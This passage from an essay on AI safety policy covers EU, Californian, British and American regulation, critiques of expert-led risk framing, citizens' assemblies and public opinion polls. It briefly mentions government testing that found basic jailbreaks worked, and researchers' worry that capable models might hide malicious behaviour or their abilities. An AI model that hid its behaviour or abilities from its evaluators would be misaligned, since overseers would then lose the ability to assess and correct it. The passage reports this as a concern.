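The movement's arguments influenced law most in Europe. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. In autumn 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code agree to assess their most capable models for four dangers: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code is one way to meet duties that companies have under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign.

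The same Act bans some uses of AI outright and sets strict rules for others, such as software that screens job applicants. So a government can regulate loss of control and everyday harms at once, though putting both sets of rules into practice has been harder. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, leaving job applicants to wait longer for protection from biased hiring software. The Commission had blamed late technical standards, so the delay does not show that worry about extinction drew attention away from everyday harms.

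### The gain was partial

California nearly wrote the movement's concerns into law before Europe's code existed. SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or enormous damage, and to keep the ability to shut them down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

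Newsom said the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting. Sociotechnical critics of AI safety had been making much the same point. The objection is reasonable, but it is less persuasive as the explanation for the veto because the state's largest companies also wanted one.

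A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not make companies liable for a catastrophe in the way the earlier bill would have. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027. These laws bind the companies, but the penalties are small. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

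The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. His first advisory board included three security officials, which supports his claim.

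The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* notes that Sunak founded the institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had any plan to address the harms the agency would no longer focus on. That same week, Britain and the United States refused to sign an international agreement at the Paris summit that followed Bletchley.

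The American change went further. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order under which NIST had set up its institute. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. The Department of Commerce said the centre would be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary testing agreements, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

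The word "demonstrable" largely excludes loss of control, which nobody can demonstrate before it happens. The centre would also look for hidden, malicious behaviour, but the department mentioned this only when discussing the AI systems of America's adversaries. AI safety researchers worry that any sufficiently capable model, including an American one, might behave this way.

Trump was no more receptive when the heads of the companies asked for restraint. Axios reported in September 2026, a few days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, that the president had rejected guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally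 binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

Trump had also tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. His budget bill included a ban on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government had accepted the companies' promises while resisting the weaker but enforceable duties that states had passed.

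### Whose risks did officials adopt?

STS scholars have long complained that governments ask a few experts what is dangerous and then treat everything else as secondary. Jasanoff set out the general problem in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). Officials manage risk with predictive methods, such as cost-benefit analysis, that she calls technologies of hubris. These methods work tolerably well on dangers that are already defined, but they overlook whatever falls outside the definition, and their reliance on numbers and specialists makes that definition hard for anyone else to challenge. Jasanoff would keep these methods but have officials also ask how a problem has been framed, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and how society can learn from what goes wrong.

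The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The program was far simpler than ChatGPT, so an institute that tests only the most capable models would never have examined it. Parents who lost their benefits would have known that something was wrong long before an evaluator did.

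It is less clear that AI safety's framing drove such cases off the agenda. In the United States, the people who narrowed the institute's work had no sympathy with the AI safety movement and dropped much of its agenda as well. In Britain, a minister made the change to reassure the public about crime and to promote growth, and he announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day. Officials kept the parts of AI safety that resembled ordinary security work, such as testing whether a model helps people build weapons. The decision to narrow the *International AI Safety Report* is better evidence for the critics, because the report's chair and writers made that decision themselves.

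Security work raises problems that should concern both camps. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which came while AI companies were offering their models for military use. AI Now warned that such models have weaknesses an enemy could exploit. A body that helps the armed forces adopt a technology may also find it harder to advise them against using it.

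### What testers can do that the public cannot

Defenders of the institutes can answer that expert testing is a check on power. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI regulation right. If that had remained true, ministers would have had to believe whatever the companies told them. In April 2024 the British institute tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", requests worded to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. An ordinary user might have found one such trick by chance, but it took specialists to establish that the weakness was general. The finding was useful to people worried about either fraud or extinction.

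Some warnings also take technical skill to assess. If a company claims that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, only people who understand both pathogens and models can tell whether its test was serious. The crashed airliner and the nuclear flask showed how easily a demonstration can mislead people without that knowledge.

But skill in testing does not settle how much risk is acceptable, or whether testing weapons is more urgent than testing benefits systems. Collins and Evans kept those political questions separate from the technical ones, and Jasanoff complains that officials let the specialists answer both. The institute also depends on the co-operation of the firms it checks, because Britain has passed no law that obliges a company to hand over an unreleased model.

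### Asking the public

Jack Stilgoe, a science and technology studies scholar at University College London and a member of the team behind the UCL survey, proposed citizens' assemblies as a remedy in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (2024), an article in *Science*. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery to reflect the population. They hear evidence from experts and campaigners over several meetings, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended a far more liberal abortion law in 2017, and the following year about two-thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. Belgium brought 60 randomly chosen people together over three weekends in 2024 to discuss AI.

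Citizens' assemblies suit political questions about AI. Sixty people with time to listen could say whether the benefits of a faster rollout are worth a given risk, or which harms an institute should look into first, and their answer would be better informed than a poll. They could not find out whether a model was hiding its abilities. Somebody also has to choose the question and the witnesses, and an assembly asked how to prevent extinction would start from a different framing than one asked how to protect workers. Governments can also ignore an assembly's recommendations. France's climate convention of 150 citizens submitted 149 proposals in 2020, and many of its members felt that the government had weakened them.

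O'Donovan and colleagues hope for public dialogue of this kind, but fear that the chance may soon pass because private companies are taking over AI research. Their survey also suggests an obstacle, since researchers who see the public mainly as people who need correcting are unlikely to ask for its advice. When asked for their single greatest worry, 5.4 per cent of researchers gave answers about the public misunderstanding AI, more than named existential risk.

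### Is AI safety closer to the public than the profession is?

The American public is probably more willing than AI researchers to slow development. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, while the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were evenly divided between faster and slower development. Experts are also more optimistic about AI's effects. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The gap is smaller on regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both of Pew's groups wanted more of it.

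The public was cautious about AI before the movement had influence over governments. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, 82 per cent said that robots and AI should be carefully managed, and 12 per cent expected that machines able to do most human work would be extremely bad, possibly to the point of extinction. Pew found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025, so two years of official warnings did little to change that share.

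People also want caution for reasons other than those AI safety researchers give. In the British poll that the UCL team used, the public's fourth most common fear was worse customer service. A majority in favour of slowing down is therefore not a majority for AI safety's argument, and a campaigner who claims otherwise is doing what Etzioni did with his poll.

For most of its history, the AI safety movement did not appeal to the public. Campos and Schiff call it an elite-led project and compare it with the nuclear safety community. Climate change and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes as social problems early on, but AI safety researchers presented theirs as a technical problem, and few people outside the field cared about it.

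The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, along with people as far apart as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction but did not sign this one.

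In principle this gives the public a veto, which neither the AAAI panel nor the founders of the AI companies had offered. The signatories did not say how to measure public support, and a poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could give different answers. The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans said superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute had a cause to promote, few people would say they want an unsafe machine, and most respondents had probably given the subject little thought.

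The table sets out where the field stood with each group over sixteen years.

| Year | Companies | Governments | University departments | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind founded with help from Yudkowsky's contacts; little interest elsewhere | No dedicated body | An institute at Oxford, under a philosopher; most AI researchers ignore or dismiss the idea | Little known outside science fiction |
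| 2018 | Safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Mentions in policy papers | Russell's centre at Berkeley; some technical work accepted by mainstream researchers | 82% of Americans want AI carefully managed; 12% expect advanced AI to be extremely bad |
| 2023 | Heads of leading companies sign the statement on extinction | Bletchley Declaration; British and American institutes announced | Hundreds of professors sign the statement; median researcher puts extinction or similar at 5% | 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI |
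| 2026 | More than 1,100 employees ask for ways to control the pace; some training paused, but development continues | Institutes renamed; voluntary accord in Washington; binding rules in the EU and some American states | Safety papers common at the main conferences; median estimate 10% in the latest survey | In a campaigners' poll from late 2025, 64% of Americans want superhuman AI delayed or never built |
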